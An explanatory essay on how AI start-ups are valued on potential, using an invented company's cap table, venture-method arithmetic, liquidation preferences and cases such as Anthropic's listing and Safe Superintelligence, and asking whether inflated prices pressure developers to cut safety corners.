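# Start-up valuation on potential and the ethical pressure it puts on AI developers

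## How start-ups are financed, and the argument in outline

Valuation on potential is the practice of pricing a company mainly on the results investors expect from it, and much less on what it earns today. Investors have long priced young technology companies this way, and they now do the same with many developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The people who run these companies have to meet those expectations, and some lawyers, economists and journalists think this pushes them to compromise on honesty and safety, especially when outsiders cannot read the accounts and nobody can overrule the founders.

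If that pressure exists, it operates through ordinary start-up financing. Tarnwood, an imaginary company with invented numbers but a common structure, illustrates how this financing works.

### From founding to a stock market listing

Two researchers leave a university to build AI models and found Tarnwood. They issue themselves 8 million common shares, the basic kind, which carry votes and a claim on whatever money is left after everyone with a prior claim has been paid. They pay almost nothing for the shares because the company has few assets. They also reserve 2 million shares for staff, known as the option pool. Over years of work, an employee gradually earns the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The legal scholar Pollman (2019) explains in *Startup Governance* that start-ups pay people this way because they are short of cash for salaries and because a stake gives staff an interest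 in the company's growth.

Banks rarely lend to a company with no track record and nothing to repossess, so Tarnwood sells shares in a series of funding rounds. Angel investors, wealthy people who invest their own money, come first and buy 2.5 million common shares at $1 each. At that price the 10 million existing shares are worth $10 million, which is the pre-money valuation. Add the new $2.5 million and the post-money valuation is $12.5 million. A year or so later a venture capital firm, which invests other people's money in start-ups, buys 3.125 million shares at $4 in a round that the trade labels Series A. Then Tarnwood shows off a model that impresses everybody, and new investors put in $250 million at $64 a share (Series B). The cap table, the list of who owns the company and on what terms, now looks like this:

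| Holder | Kind of share | Number | Price paid | Stake | Value at $64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Common | 8,000,000 | Almost nothing | 41.0% | $512m |
| Option pool | Rights to common | 2,000,000 | None yet | 10.2% | $128m |
| Angels | Common | 2,500,000 | $1 | 12.8% | $160m |
| Series A | Preferred | 3,125,000 | $4 | 16.0% | $200m |
| Series B | Preferred | 3,906,250 | $64 | 20.0% | $250m |
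| Total | | 19,531,250 | | 100% | $1,250m |

The founders' stake has shrunk from 80 percent to 41 percent, which investors call dilution, while its value on paper has grown to half a billion dollars. Real founders tend to lose somewhat more because investors expect a company to enlarge the option pool as it hires, as Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) notes. Pollman cites industry figures in which founders and employees together own about 70 percent of a start-up after the first outside investment and about 38 percent by Series C.

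Tarnwood's $1.25 billion valuation makes it a "unicorn", the venture investor Aileen Lee's name for a private company worth a billion dollars or more. Investors have put in $265 million altogether, and the valuation comes from multiplying the newest share price by the total number of shares. This treats all shares as equal, but the venture investors hold preferred shares. These usually carry a liquidation preference, which lets them take back their money in a sale or closure before founders and staff get anything. They can also convert their shares into common ones when that would earn them more.

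Suppose a larger company buys Tarnwood for $300 million, and Series B is paid first. The Series B investors get back their $250 million, and the Series A investors then get their $12.5 million. That leaves $37.5 million for 12.5 million common shares, or $3 each. The founders own 41 percent of the company but get $24 million, 8 percent of the price. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, valued each class of share separately at 135 American unicorns and found that reported post-money valuations averaged 48 percent above fair value.

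Some investors get stronger terms than Tarnwood's. Pollman gives the example of the payments company Square, whose Series E investors paid $15.46 a share and were guaranteed at least $18.56 a share in a stock market listing. Square listed at $9, so those investors received extra shares.

Investors also get seats on the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, in return for their money. In one sample that Pollman cites, founders held 34 percent of the seats after Series A and 21 percent after Series B. Founders' share usually falls in this way, but some keep control of the board into the late stages.

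Tarnwood is still losing money, so it will need another round soon. Pollman says rounds are normally twelve to twenty-four months apart. If the new investors pay less than $64 a share, that is a down round. The existing owners then give up more of the company for the same cash, and options to buy shares at more than their new value give employees little reason to stay.

Investors eventually want their money out, and they get it through an exit. The company is either sold to another company or listed through an initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy its shares. Sales are far more common. Pollman reports 750 acquisitions and 59 listings of American venture-backed companies in 2017. To list in the United States, a company must file a prospectus, the Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took this route in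 2026. It submitted a confidential draft on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Trading began on November 19. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

A company can be famous for years before a prospectus gives the public its first proper look at it. *Fraud in startups* (Gleason, Kannan and Rauch, 2022) gives the example of WeWork, which rented out shared offices. Outsiders first saw its audited accounts in August 2019, nine years after it was founded, when it was already valued at $47 billion.

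### Why venture funds need a few giants

A venture firm that pays $64 a share for a company that loses money is investing from a fund, which it raises from pension schemes, endowments and other institutions, usually for ten years. The firm keeps a yearly fee and part of the profits. Most of the fund's investments will disappoint. Gleason and colleagues cite research in which 70 to 80 percent of start-ups miss their projected return and as many as 40 percent lose investors all their money.

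A fund might invest $10 million in each of twenty companies, hoping to turn its $200 million into $600 million. If eight companies return nothing and seven return only their $10 million, the last five must bring in $530 million, more than ten times what the fund paid for them. In practice, one or two of those five will usually bring in most of it. Pollman's example is Sequoia Capital, which invested $60 million in the messaging service WhatsApp and made about fifty times that when Facebook bought it.

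If the five good companies had only doubled in value, the fund would have ended with $170 million, a loss. So a business that can safely double is a poor choice for the portfolio. Investors look for companies that might become enormous, and once they own part of one, they have reason to prefer a bold plan to a safe one. Tarnwood's founders are in a different position because they have one company, while the fund has twenty.

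### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument that these arrangements endanger honesty and safety at AI companies has five premises.

1. Investors price AI companies largely on potential. Tarnwood is an easy case, but a company with large sales can fit the description too. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a figure given by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and a price of $1 trillion is still about fifteen times that revenue scaled up to a year.
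2. A price far above results presses managers to protect it. Tarnwood's next round, its staff's options and its founders' fortunes all depend on investors continuing to believe in $64.
3. Opacity hides how they do so. Opacity here means that outsiders cannot check what a company claims about its finances, its technology or its safety. Tarnwood publishes no accounts, and only its own people know how it tested its model.
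4. Founder control weakens the people who could stop them. Where founders can decide the votes of the board or the shareholders, a director who objects can argue or resign and not much else.
5. Safety work costs the company time and money, while much of its benefit goes to others.

The conclusion is that such companies will cut more corners than they otherwise would, unless something prevents it.

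To illustrate the premise about safety work, suppose two more months of testing would cost Tarnwood $40 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. The testing would prevent $80 million in expected damage (8 percent of $1 billion), twice its cost. But if Tarnwood would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the testing would save it only $16 million on average, and a company that considers only its own finances would skip it. If the delay could also turn the next funding round into a down round, the testing would cost Tarnwood well over $40 million, which strengthens its financial case for skipping the tests even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

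The price and the uneven spread of benefits and harms supply a motive, and opacity and founder control remove obstacles to acting on it. The argument fails without the motive, whereas a company with open books and a strong board might still feel the pressure but find it harder to give in. The conclusion compares a company's conduct with what it would have been at a lower price. A highly valued company could be less careful than it would have been and still more careful than its rivals, so an example of good conduct does not refute the argument, nor does a scandal prove it.

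The argument draws on several writers. The finance scholar Jensen (2005), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, argued that a share price far above what a company can deliver sets off forces that destroy part of the company's real value. Pollman explains why the boards of private companies, which need the valuation to keep rising, may put growth ahead of oversight and leave costs to society unchecked. Critics of the AI listings have applied these concerns to safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at such a company can refuse when commercial interests conflict with the mission. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target.

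### What counts as cutting a corner

The phrase covers very different kinds of conduct, and the argument is hard to assess without separating them. Suppose Tarnwood's own policy is to run six weeks of safety tests before a release, and a rival is about to launch.

Tarnwood might run no tests and tell its customers and investors that it had completed them. That is fraud, which means knowingly deceiving people to get money or some other advantage from them. Or it might stop testing after two weeks and publish a report that calls the testing "extensive". This may well be legal, but it is unethical because readers come away with a false belief and users carry a risk they never agreed to. Or Tarnwood might finish the tests, spend most of its cash on training a new model, and tell its investors that it is doing so and that the model may turn out badly. This is ordinary risk-taking, because the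 investors know they could lose their money. Since so many start-ups fail, nobody can infer misconduct from a collapse alone.

From here on, a safety shortcut means dropping or rushing a test, safeguard or disclosure that the company's own policy or accepted practice calls for, to gain time or money. Many shortcuts will fall into the same category as the two-week test. A shortcut becomes fraud when the company lies about it to people who rely on its word.

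The start-up slogan "fake it till you make it" blurs these lines, and Gleason and colleagues show how wide a range of behaviour it can cover. They put Theranos, which pretended to have a working blood-testing machine, at one end of that range. They also describe software firms that sell what looks like an automated product while the system behind it is unfinished or people do the work by hand. Whether these firms are deceiving anyone depends on what they have told their customers. Another example is Uber, which launched its ride service in a legal grey area and grew too popular for regulators to stop easily.

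Managers at established companies also shape their figures for investors. Jensen cites a survey that asked 401 chief financial officers what they might do, within the accounting rules, if a quarter's earnings looked likely to miss their target. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and almost 40 percent said they would book revenue early where the rules allowed it. Jensen calls it lying when managers arrange figures to show investors what they want to see, even if it is legal. That is harsh on a company that only postpones an advertising campaign, but he is right that a manager can obey every accounting rule and still leave investors with a wrong idea of the business.

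### The rival view

Defenders of high valuations draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that high prices provide the money and independence that safety needs. In Tarnwood's cap table, the existing owners gave up 20 percent of the company to raise $250 million at $64 a share. At $16 a share they would have given up half, and the founders would have kept about 26 percent instead of 41. The high price therefore left the founders with far more say over how to spend the money, including on tests that earn nothing. On this view founder control can be a protection, because founders who care about safety can refuse investors who do not.

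Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this line on the day of the listing. NPR quotes him promising to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and adding that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Unlike Tarnwood, a company with that much money can afford to hold back a model for some months.

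Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School was less confident. He told NPR that if a decision made for safety hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. He and Amodei agree that the listing raised a great deal of money, but they disagree about whether having cash frees a company's managers more than having to keep up the share price constrains them.

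## Pricing a company on what it may become

Buyers can value a company with steady profits by multiplying those profits. If it earns $100 million a year and similar companies sell for fifteen times their annual profits, it is worth roughly $1.5 billion. Tarnwood has only losses, so its investors guess what the company might be worth when they sell their shares, then reduce that figure to account for the risk that it never reaches that value and the years they will have to wait.

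### The venture method

Investors call this the venture method. In its simplest form it is one line of arithmetic:

price today = (chance of success × value at exit) ÷ (1 + required return)^(years to exit)

The required return is the yearly gain investors demand for tying up money in something so risky. The formula assigns failure a value of zero.

Suppose investors give Tarnwood a 5 percent chance of being worth $100 billion in seven years, and want a return of 25 percent a year. Five percent of $100 billion is $5 billion. Money that grows by 25 percent a year multiplies about 4.77 times in seven years, so the price today is $5 billion divided by 4.77, or $1.05 billion. An investor who pays that price will probably lose everything, but will get back about 95 times their money if the company succeeds.

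Small changes in these guesses have large effects:

| What changes | Price today | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.05bn | |
| Chance of success is 6 percent, not 5 | $1.26bn | +$210m |
| Value at exit is $120bn, not $100bn | $1.26bn | +$210m |
| Exit comes a year later | $0.84bn | −$210m |
| Required return is 30 percent, not 25 | $0.80bn | −$250m |

With a 6 percent chance of success, the price is almost exactly the $1.25 billion at which Tarnwood's Series B investors valued it. On the same assumptions, the Series A valuation of $62.5 million implied a chance of about 0.3 percent. Between the two rounds, Tarnwood showed people an impressive model. That may have made success twenty times likelier, but nobody has a record of a thousand similar companies to check this against, and an honest investor could defend 3 percent or 8 percent.

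Anything that shifts opinion by one percentage point is therefore worth $210 million on paper to Tarnwood's owners. A demonstration that costs a few million dollars might do it. If it shows what the model normally does, the higher price is fair because investors have learned something true. But the price would rise just as much, until somebody found out, if the staff had picked the one run in fifty that worked. The deal lawyer Louis Lehot writes in Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step* that a benchmark result, a surprise contract or a well-timed demonstration can reprice an AI company's future within 72 hours. The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* describes a current case, in which TypeSafe AI, a start-up developing a new kind of model, began talking to investors about raising $1 billion or more amid the excitement.

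Delay also lowers the valuation. If two extra months of safety testing delay Tarnwood's exit by the same amount, the formula reduces the $1.05 billion by about $38 million, not counting lost sales.

The simple formula also leaves out the additional shares Tarnwood will sell before its exit. If later investors end up with half the company, today's owners will get only half of the $100 billion, so they should accept a price nearer $520 million.

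The guesses also have to be plausible together across the market. If investors price a hundred start-ups the way they price Tarnwood, they are betting that about five will be worth $100 billion each. *When the music stops* (Johnsson, 2026) applies a similar check to Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building software and which investors valued at $6.6 billion. A tenfold return at that price requires a sale at $66 billion, and by Johnsson's count fewer than ten listed cloud software companies were worth more than $60 billion. Johnsson, a venture investor himself, objects to investors treating every start-up as the exception, not to any single price of this kind.

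### Terminal value

Whoever buys Tarnwood for $100 billion in seven years will be paying for the profits they expect after that. Analysts can value such expectations by forecasting the cash a company will produce each year, discounting each amount by the required return for every year of waiting, and adding the results. They cannot forecast every year forever, so they stop at some point, often the tenth year, and put a single figure, called the terminal value, on everything that follows. They usually calculate it by dividing the cash expected in the first year after the forecast by the required return minus the long-run growth rate.

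Suppose an AI company loses $1 billion a year for five years, then makes $2 billion a year for the next five. In the eleventh year it makes $5 billion, and its profit grows by 3 percent a year after that. At a required return of 15 percent, the first ten years are worth almost nothing today because the early losses cancel the later profits. The terminal value, which is the value in year ten of all later profits, is $5 billion divided by 0.12, or $41.7 billion. That is worth $10.3 billion today and makes up almost the entire price. If the analyst assumes long-run growth of 5 percent, the price rises by about $2 billion, even though the ten-year forecast is the same.

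Distant years matter for ordinary companies too. If the cash a business generates grows by 3 percent a year and its buyers require a return of 8 percent, about 62 percent of its price comes from the years after the tenth. But those buyers can judge whether 3 percent is reasonable by looking at what the business made in recent years, whereas buyers of the AI company have only losses to extrapolate from.

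Some professional investors find this hard to accept. In *Wall Street still can't price AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports on a panel where Nizar Tarhuni of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, described AI businesses that may still be burning cash in their sixth year. Their backers ask others to rest 80 percent of the present value on a terminal value twelve to fourteen years away, and Tarhuni said "I think it's hard to get people" to do that.

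### Headline price and fair value

Even if everyone agreed about Tarnwood's future, the newest investors' better terms would still make its $1.25 billion valuation too high.

Suppose Tarnwood is equally likely to be sold for $1.875 billion or for $125 million. In the larger sale, all shares count equally and each gets $96. In the smaller one, the Series B investors take the whole $125 million under their liquidation preference, which comes to $32 a share, and everybody else gets nothing. A Series B share is then worth $64 on average, which is what the investors paid, while every other share is worth $48. The whole company is worth $1 billion, ignoring the time until a sale. Nobody has lied, but the headline valuation is 25 percent too high because it prices every share at $64.

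Gornall and Strebulaev valued 135 unicorns using the share terms in each company's certificate of incorporation, the legal filing that sets out the rights of every class of share. The average unicorn had eight classes. The researchers calculated the company value at which the newest shares, with their protections, would be worth what investors had just paid. Thirty percent of the companies had promised their latest investors payment ahead of everyone else, and 15 percent had guaranteed them a return in a stock market listing. Common shares were worth less than the newest shares, and the headline price overvalued them by 56 percent. With the terms accounted for, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than a billion dollars.

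The working-paper version of the study uses Square, the payments company with the guaranteed listing price, as an example. Multiplying its newest share price, $15.46, by its 388 million shares gave the $6 billion valuation reported in newspapers. The model's estimate was $2.2 billion. Employees who valued an option by subtracting its purchase price from $15.46 would have thought it worth $6.34, compared with the model's estimate of $2.85.

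A company's reported valuation can even rise while its fair value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back ahead of other shareholders and reported a valuation 36 percent higher than before. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67 percent. They add that a company may offer such terms because money is hard to find, with no wish to mislead. Their figures come from a model that assumes how widely a company's value may vary. But leaving such terms out of a valuation can only overstate it, because a share with extra protection cannot be worth less than the same share without it. Most of the problem disappears when a company goes public, because preferred shares normally turn into common ones then.

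Some AI start-ups reach a high headline valuation faster by selling the same equity at two prices in what is really one round. Marina Temkin describes an example in StrictlyVC's *anthropic has more than doubled its arr in the last 3 months*. The venture firm Redpoint made a large part of its investment in Aaru, which simulates customers for market research, at a valuation of $450 million and a smaller part at $1 billion. Other investors paid the higher price, and Aaru could then call itself a unicorn. With an invented split of $40 million at the lower price and $10 million at the higher one, Redpoint's average price would have valued Aaru at about $506 million.

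Starcloud, which wants to put data centres in space, announced a $1.1 billion valuation in March. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the firm Benchmark had bought the first part of the round at a $250 million valuation a few days earlier.

Estimates of how common this is vary. Foley cites 20 such deals over six to twelve months in data from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. One investor told Newcomer that he saw it in about a quarter of recent deals, and six others gave similar estimates. These investors are probably describing the small set of fashionable companies they compete for, rather than start-ups in general.

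The practice can reasonably be defended. A famous investor brings customers and recruits, and may deserve a discount for that. Foley regards a higher second price as defensible if something important happened between the two sales, such as a large contract. Announcing only the higher price is harder to defend. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training company Mercor, called that "deceptive", and employees who accept options instead of salary because of the announced price probably have the most to lose. The announcement can also help the company achieve the success that the price assumes. One venture investor told Temkin that a huge number scares other firms away from backing a company's rivals.

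### When potential becomes overvaluation

It can be rational to pay a billion dollars for a company with no sales. A 5 percent chance of $100 billion has an expected value of $5 billion, and an investor who buys many such chances at the right price will do well. Jensen calls equity overvalued when the share price is so high that the company could justify it only by luck. A fairly priced long shot also needs luck to succeed, so it is easy to confuse with overvalued equity.

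They differ in whether the odds in the price are true. Suppose Tarnwood really has a 5 percent chance. If it keeps up with its plan and the chance is still 5 percent a year later, with six years remaining, the formula gives $1.31 billion. Following the plan has earned investors the 25 percent return they wanted. Now suppose the founders know that the true chance was always 1 percent. The company was worth $210 million when investors paid five times as much, and its chance of success must rise fivefold just to justify the old price. No competent plan produces that increase, so the founders are tempted to keep up appearances.

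Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is overpriced, and seeing how it turns out helps only a little. If an investor buys into twenty companies that each have a 5 percent chance of success, all twenty will fail about 36 percent of the time. If each has a 1 percent chance, all twenty will fail about 82 percent of the time. So a string of failures is weak evidence of overpricing, and one failure is hardly any evidence. A better test is to ask what a company would have to achieve to justify its price, and what outsiders know about its odds of doing so.

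### Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. That September it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, notes that SSI published no research in its first two years and that its website held little besides a mission statement and a recruitment page.

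Under the assumptions used for Tarnwood, SSI's $32 billion valuation implies a 15 percent chance that the company will be worth $1 trillion in seven years. Its earlier $5 billion valuation implied a 2.4 percent chance. A trillion-dollar valuation is no longer far-fetched for an AI company, and Sutskever's scientific record is a reason to rate his chances above an unknown founder's. But investors raised the implied chance sixfold within about a year, and the public saw nothing that could explain the increase.

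In July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. It said that its research was now worth scaling and that it would have ten times the computing power within a year. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI still had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon. Nvidia's stake cost $5 billion, according to a source quoted by Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*. The companies did not disclose a valuation, so the often-repeated figure of $32 billion dates from before the deal.

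智东西 reports that Nvidia said it had looked closely at SSI's confidential research before investing $5 billion. That makes the investment better evidence of SSI's value than one from an investor who hadn't seen the research. The evidence is still imperfect because SSI will spend heavily on Nvidia's chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that Nvidia will probably get its money back that way. A supplier that expects this can afford to pay more for shares than they are worth.

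SSI's valuation is based on potential as purely as any company's. Almost nobody outside the company has seen the research that would show whether its equity is also overvalued, so any confident answer would be a guess. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was in talks to raise money at a similar level, $40 billion or more before the new investment, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

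### Anthropic, from $965 billion to the stock market

Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Unlike SSI, it already had substantial sales. Its run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, had been $4 billion in July 2025, and the company was telling investors that it would soon pass $50 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). How far run-rates can be trusted is disputed. Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, equivalent to $43.6 billion a year, so investors were paying about 22 times annual sales.

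In November Anthropic planned to list its shares at $70 to $78 but priced them at $83. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have the right to acquire, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic had by then reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so investors were valuing it at about 22 times annualized revenue, as they had in May. Its valuation had risen by more than half in those six months, essentially all because of growth in sales.

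Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Within a week they had dropped to under $83, more than a quarter below the opening price (Lichtenberg).

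Anthropic's business cannot have shrunk by a quarter in a week. Part of the fall came from the wider market, since American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day of the listing (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The market for the shares was also thin. The $81.3 billion offering was larger than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), but it covered only about 5 percent of the company, so trading in that small portion set the price for the rest. Even so, a swing of about $500 billion suggests that the known facts are consistent with a wide range of values for the company.

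If shareholders want a return of 15 percent a year for five years on a $1.5 trillion valuation, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3 trillion in 2031. If investors then pay 25 times annual profits, it would need to earn about $120 billion a year, which would take $400 billion in revenue at a 30 percent profit margin. That is six times its third-quarter pace. Sales grew by 45 percent in that quarter, and a little under five more quarters like it would be enough. On those numbers, the price depends on very fast growth continuing for a while, but not on luck in Jensen's sense. Mowshowitz, who calls the 45 percent a slowdown, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or twelve years of sales at the third-quarter pace. If growth stalled, those commitments would make a disappointing result much worse.

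Its present profits, on the other hand, justify little of the price. The third quarter's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, which comes to about $7.4 billion a year. At 25 times profits that supports $185 billion, an eighth of the listing value. One can fairly object that Anthropic holds its profits down by spending on future models. With a 30 percent margin, today's sales would support about $500 billion, or a third. (The accounts also contain a loss of some $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this arose because Anthropic's share price went up, which raised the paper value of notes that convert into shares.)

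"Potential rather than performance" therefore describes SSI completely but Anthropic only partly. Between two thirds and seven eighths of Anthropic's price rests on future growth, which investors believe in because of the growth the company has already achieved. Tarhuni told the panel that Anthropic's combination of size and start-up growth makes investors comfortable relying on its cash flows two or three years ahead, whereas other AI companies ask them to look past year ten. Anthropic's shareholders will also see new results every quarter, so they can find out fairly soon if they have paid too much, while SSI's investors have no sales figures to check.

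## The pressure to live up to a price

Anthropic's shareholders are counting on several more quarters of very fast growth, and SSI's investors are counting on a discovery. People inside each company have to produce those results. Jensen's theory is about what managers do when they realise they can't meet such expectations.

### From optimism to fraud

Jensen is concerned with large errors, where the share price is two or even ten times what a company is worth. His test for managers is that their shares are overvalued if they can see no way to deliver the performance the price requires. Managers may know this long before investors do, because they are the first to see cancelled orders and failed experiments.

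A high price is pleasant at first, and Jensen compares it to heroin. The chief executive is on television, everybody's options are gaining value and investors are eager to put in more money. But the company then has to produce results that justify the price. Jensen cites research in which the shares of companies that beat analysts' quarterly forecasts did 5.5 percent better than those of similar-sized companies, while the shares of companies that fell short did about 5 percent worse. Managers who are slightly behind therefore have a reason to sound confident and to book some of next quarter's sales early, which makes the next quarter's forecast harder to meet.

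Suppose investors expect a company's quarterly sales to grow 10 percent each quarter from $100 million, but customers never buy more than $100 million a quarter. In the second quarter, the managers borrow $10 million of sales from the third to reach their target of $110 million. That leaves $90 million for the third quarter, when the target is $121 million, so they borrow $31 million. They have to borrow $64 million in the fourth quarter and $110 million in the fifth, which is more than customers buy in a quarter.

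In Jensen's account, when smaller measures are no longer enough, managers use their overvalued shares to buy other companies, whose sales make growth look healthy. They also spend cheap capital on ventures that excite investors but will probably lose money. When that stops working, some falsify the accounts. Each step destroys part of the real business and leaves the share price as unjustified as before.

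The honest course would be to tell investors that the price is too high. Jensen calls this value resetting and argues that it destroys no value, since the excess would have vanished anyway. But a chief executive would have to ask the board to help bring the share price down, and Jensen expects the board to reply, "If you can't do it, we will get someone who can". When rivals are overvalued too, their reported results make the target look achievable. Takeovers can't solve the problem either, because a buyer can profit by improving a cheap, badly run company but not by buying an overpriced one and correcting its price.

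Jensen's main example is the energy trader Enron. At its peak the stock market valued it at $70 billion, but he guesses that it was worth about $30 billion, as a good and innovative business. Its managers could have let the market value fall to that level, but they defended the extra $40 billion by manipulating the accounts, hiding debts in partnerships and overselling a new broadband venture. A trading company depends on the trust of its trading partners, so when the deception came out Enron lost the $30 billion as well.

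Managers can also ruin a company without deceiving anybody. Toby Lenk ran eToys, an online toy shop whose listing in May 1999 made his shares worth $850 million. He told his finance chief that day, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." He still expanded the company to fit its share price. It built capacity for $500 million of sales, never sold more than $200 million and filed for bankruptcy 21 months after the listing.

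### How far the evidence supports Jensen

Jensen chose Enron and eToys as examples. For broader evidence, he cites Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz's study of company takeovers. Between 1998 and 2001, shareholders of acquiring companies lost $240 billion in the three days around the announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in the whole of the 1980s. The worst losses were at highly valued buyers that paid mostly with their own shares, as the theory predicts. But shareholders in those deals lost $2.31 for every dollar the company spent, more than the purchase alone could have wasted, so much of the loss must have come from investors changing their minds about the buyer itself. That part is value resetting, so the $240 billion overstates the damage.

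In *Overvaluation and earnings management*, Duong and Pescetto test the theory more directly. They estimated what companies listed in London between 1995 and 2012 were really worth and compared the estimates with market prices. In every industry and year, they classed the most overpriced 5 percent as substantially overvalued and the next 15 percent as relatively overvalued. Then they checked whether managers had inflated profits, either through accounting judgements such as when to record a sale or by cutting spending on things like research and advertising.

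The substantially overvalued companies did both in the following year. The relatively overvalued ones did not inflate their accounts, and spent more than expected on such things as research and advertising, especially if they were still expanding. Duong and Pescetto think the managers of these relatively overvalued companies believed they could grow enough to justify the price.

The study estimates true value with a model, which may sometimes classify a company with excellent prospects as overpriced. The 5 percent cut-off is also arbitrary, though others gave much the same result. If the finding holds for AI companies, a somewhat inflated price may do little harm to honesty until managers stop believing in it. Such a price could still harm safety, because a company that spends freely on growth to justify its price may spend very little on testing.

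Duong and Pescetto summarise an earlier study by Badertscher, which found that overvalued companies relied on accounting tricks for the first three years and turned to real cuts after that. An overvalued AI developer might therefore spare its safety budget at first and cut it later.

### What start-ups fear

Tarnwood has no quarterly forecasts to beat. Investors reassess its price only when it needs new money, every year or two, but a low price then costs more than a bad quarter does. If it raises another $250 million at $64 a share, its founders' stake falls from 41 percent to 34 percent. At $16 a share, their stake falls to 23 percent. An employee with options to buy 10,000 shares at $40 has a paper gain of $240,000 at the higher price and nothing at the lower one. An alarming test result is most unwelcome in the months before a funding round, when it might cost everyone at the company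 money.

Jensen thinks that once a company's share price is too high, paying people in shares and options is "like throwing gasoline on a fire", because staff then gain by keeping the price there. He cites a comparison of 100 companies that had to correct their published earnings with 100 similar ones that did not. The chief executives of the first group held options with an average paper profit of $30.1 million, compared with $2.3 million in the second. Jensen wanted a better test, which would look at all companies to see whether those that pay more in shares correct their accounts more often.

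The sums at AI companies are much larger. NPR puts the combined shares of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold more than $20 billion apiece, the others average at most about $17 million. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that this much money will "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". It could also reduce the pressure, since somebody who already has $17 million can afford to resign over a safety test. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, and the price matters less to them as they sell more.

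### When gambling pays

A liquidation preference can attract founders to a gamble that is bad for the company as a whole. Suppose investors hold a $1 billion preference in a start-up, which they can convert into half the company. A careful launch would make the company worth $1.1 billion for certain. A rushed launch would have a 20 percent chance of making it worth $4 billion, and would otherwise leave it worth $200 million.

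| | Whole company | Investors | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful launch | $1.1bn | $1.0bn | $0.1bn |
| Rushed launch succeeds (20%) | $4.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Rushed launch fails (80%) | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | $0 |
| Rushed launch, on average | $0.96bn | $0.56bn | $0.4bn |

Rushing lowers the company's average value by $140 million but quadruples the founders' expected payoff. They share fully in a success, and a failure costs them only the $100 million they would have made from the careful launch. Economists call this a convex payoff, a reward that grows with large successes but does not shrink further with large failures.

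If the founders rush, the investors lose $440 million on average, so in this case the investors, rather than the founders, have a reason to insist on care. The investors can't do that if the founders control the board. Once success is worth more than $8.4 billion, the investors favor rushing too, because a 20 percent chance of owning half of such a company makes up for the likely loss of their preference.

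None of these figures includes harm to anybody else. Suppose the rushed launch also has a 10 percent chance of doing $3 billion of damage to outsiders. That damage averages $300 million and lowers the total value of rushing to $0.66 billion, but the numbers in the table stay the same because the company will never pay for it. Better share terms would not fix this problem. If success were worth $5 billion, rushing would be worth $1.16 billion on average to the company, so even founders and investors who split everything equally would prefer it. Including the damage, rushing would be worth $0.86 billion, well below the careful launch.

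The preference has less effect when the company is worth far more than investors put in. If every outcome in the table were ten times larger and the preference stayed at $1 billion, the founders would get $5.5 billion from the careful launch and $4.8 billion on average from the rushed one, so they would choose the careful launch. Tarnwood's valuation is nearly five times its preferences, so the temptation to rush is weak while things go well and grows if the company disappoints. A stock market listing usually removes both the preferences and this temptation.

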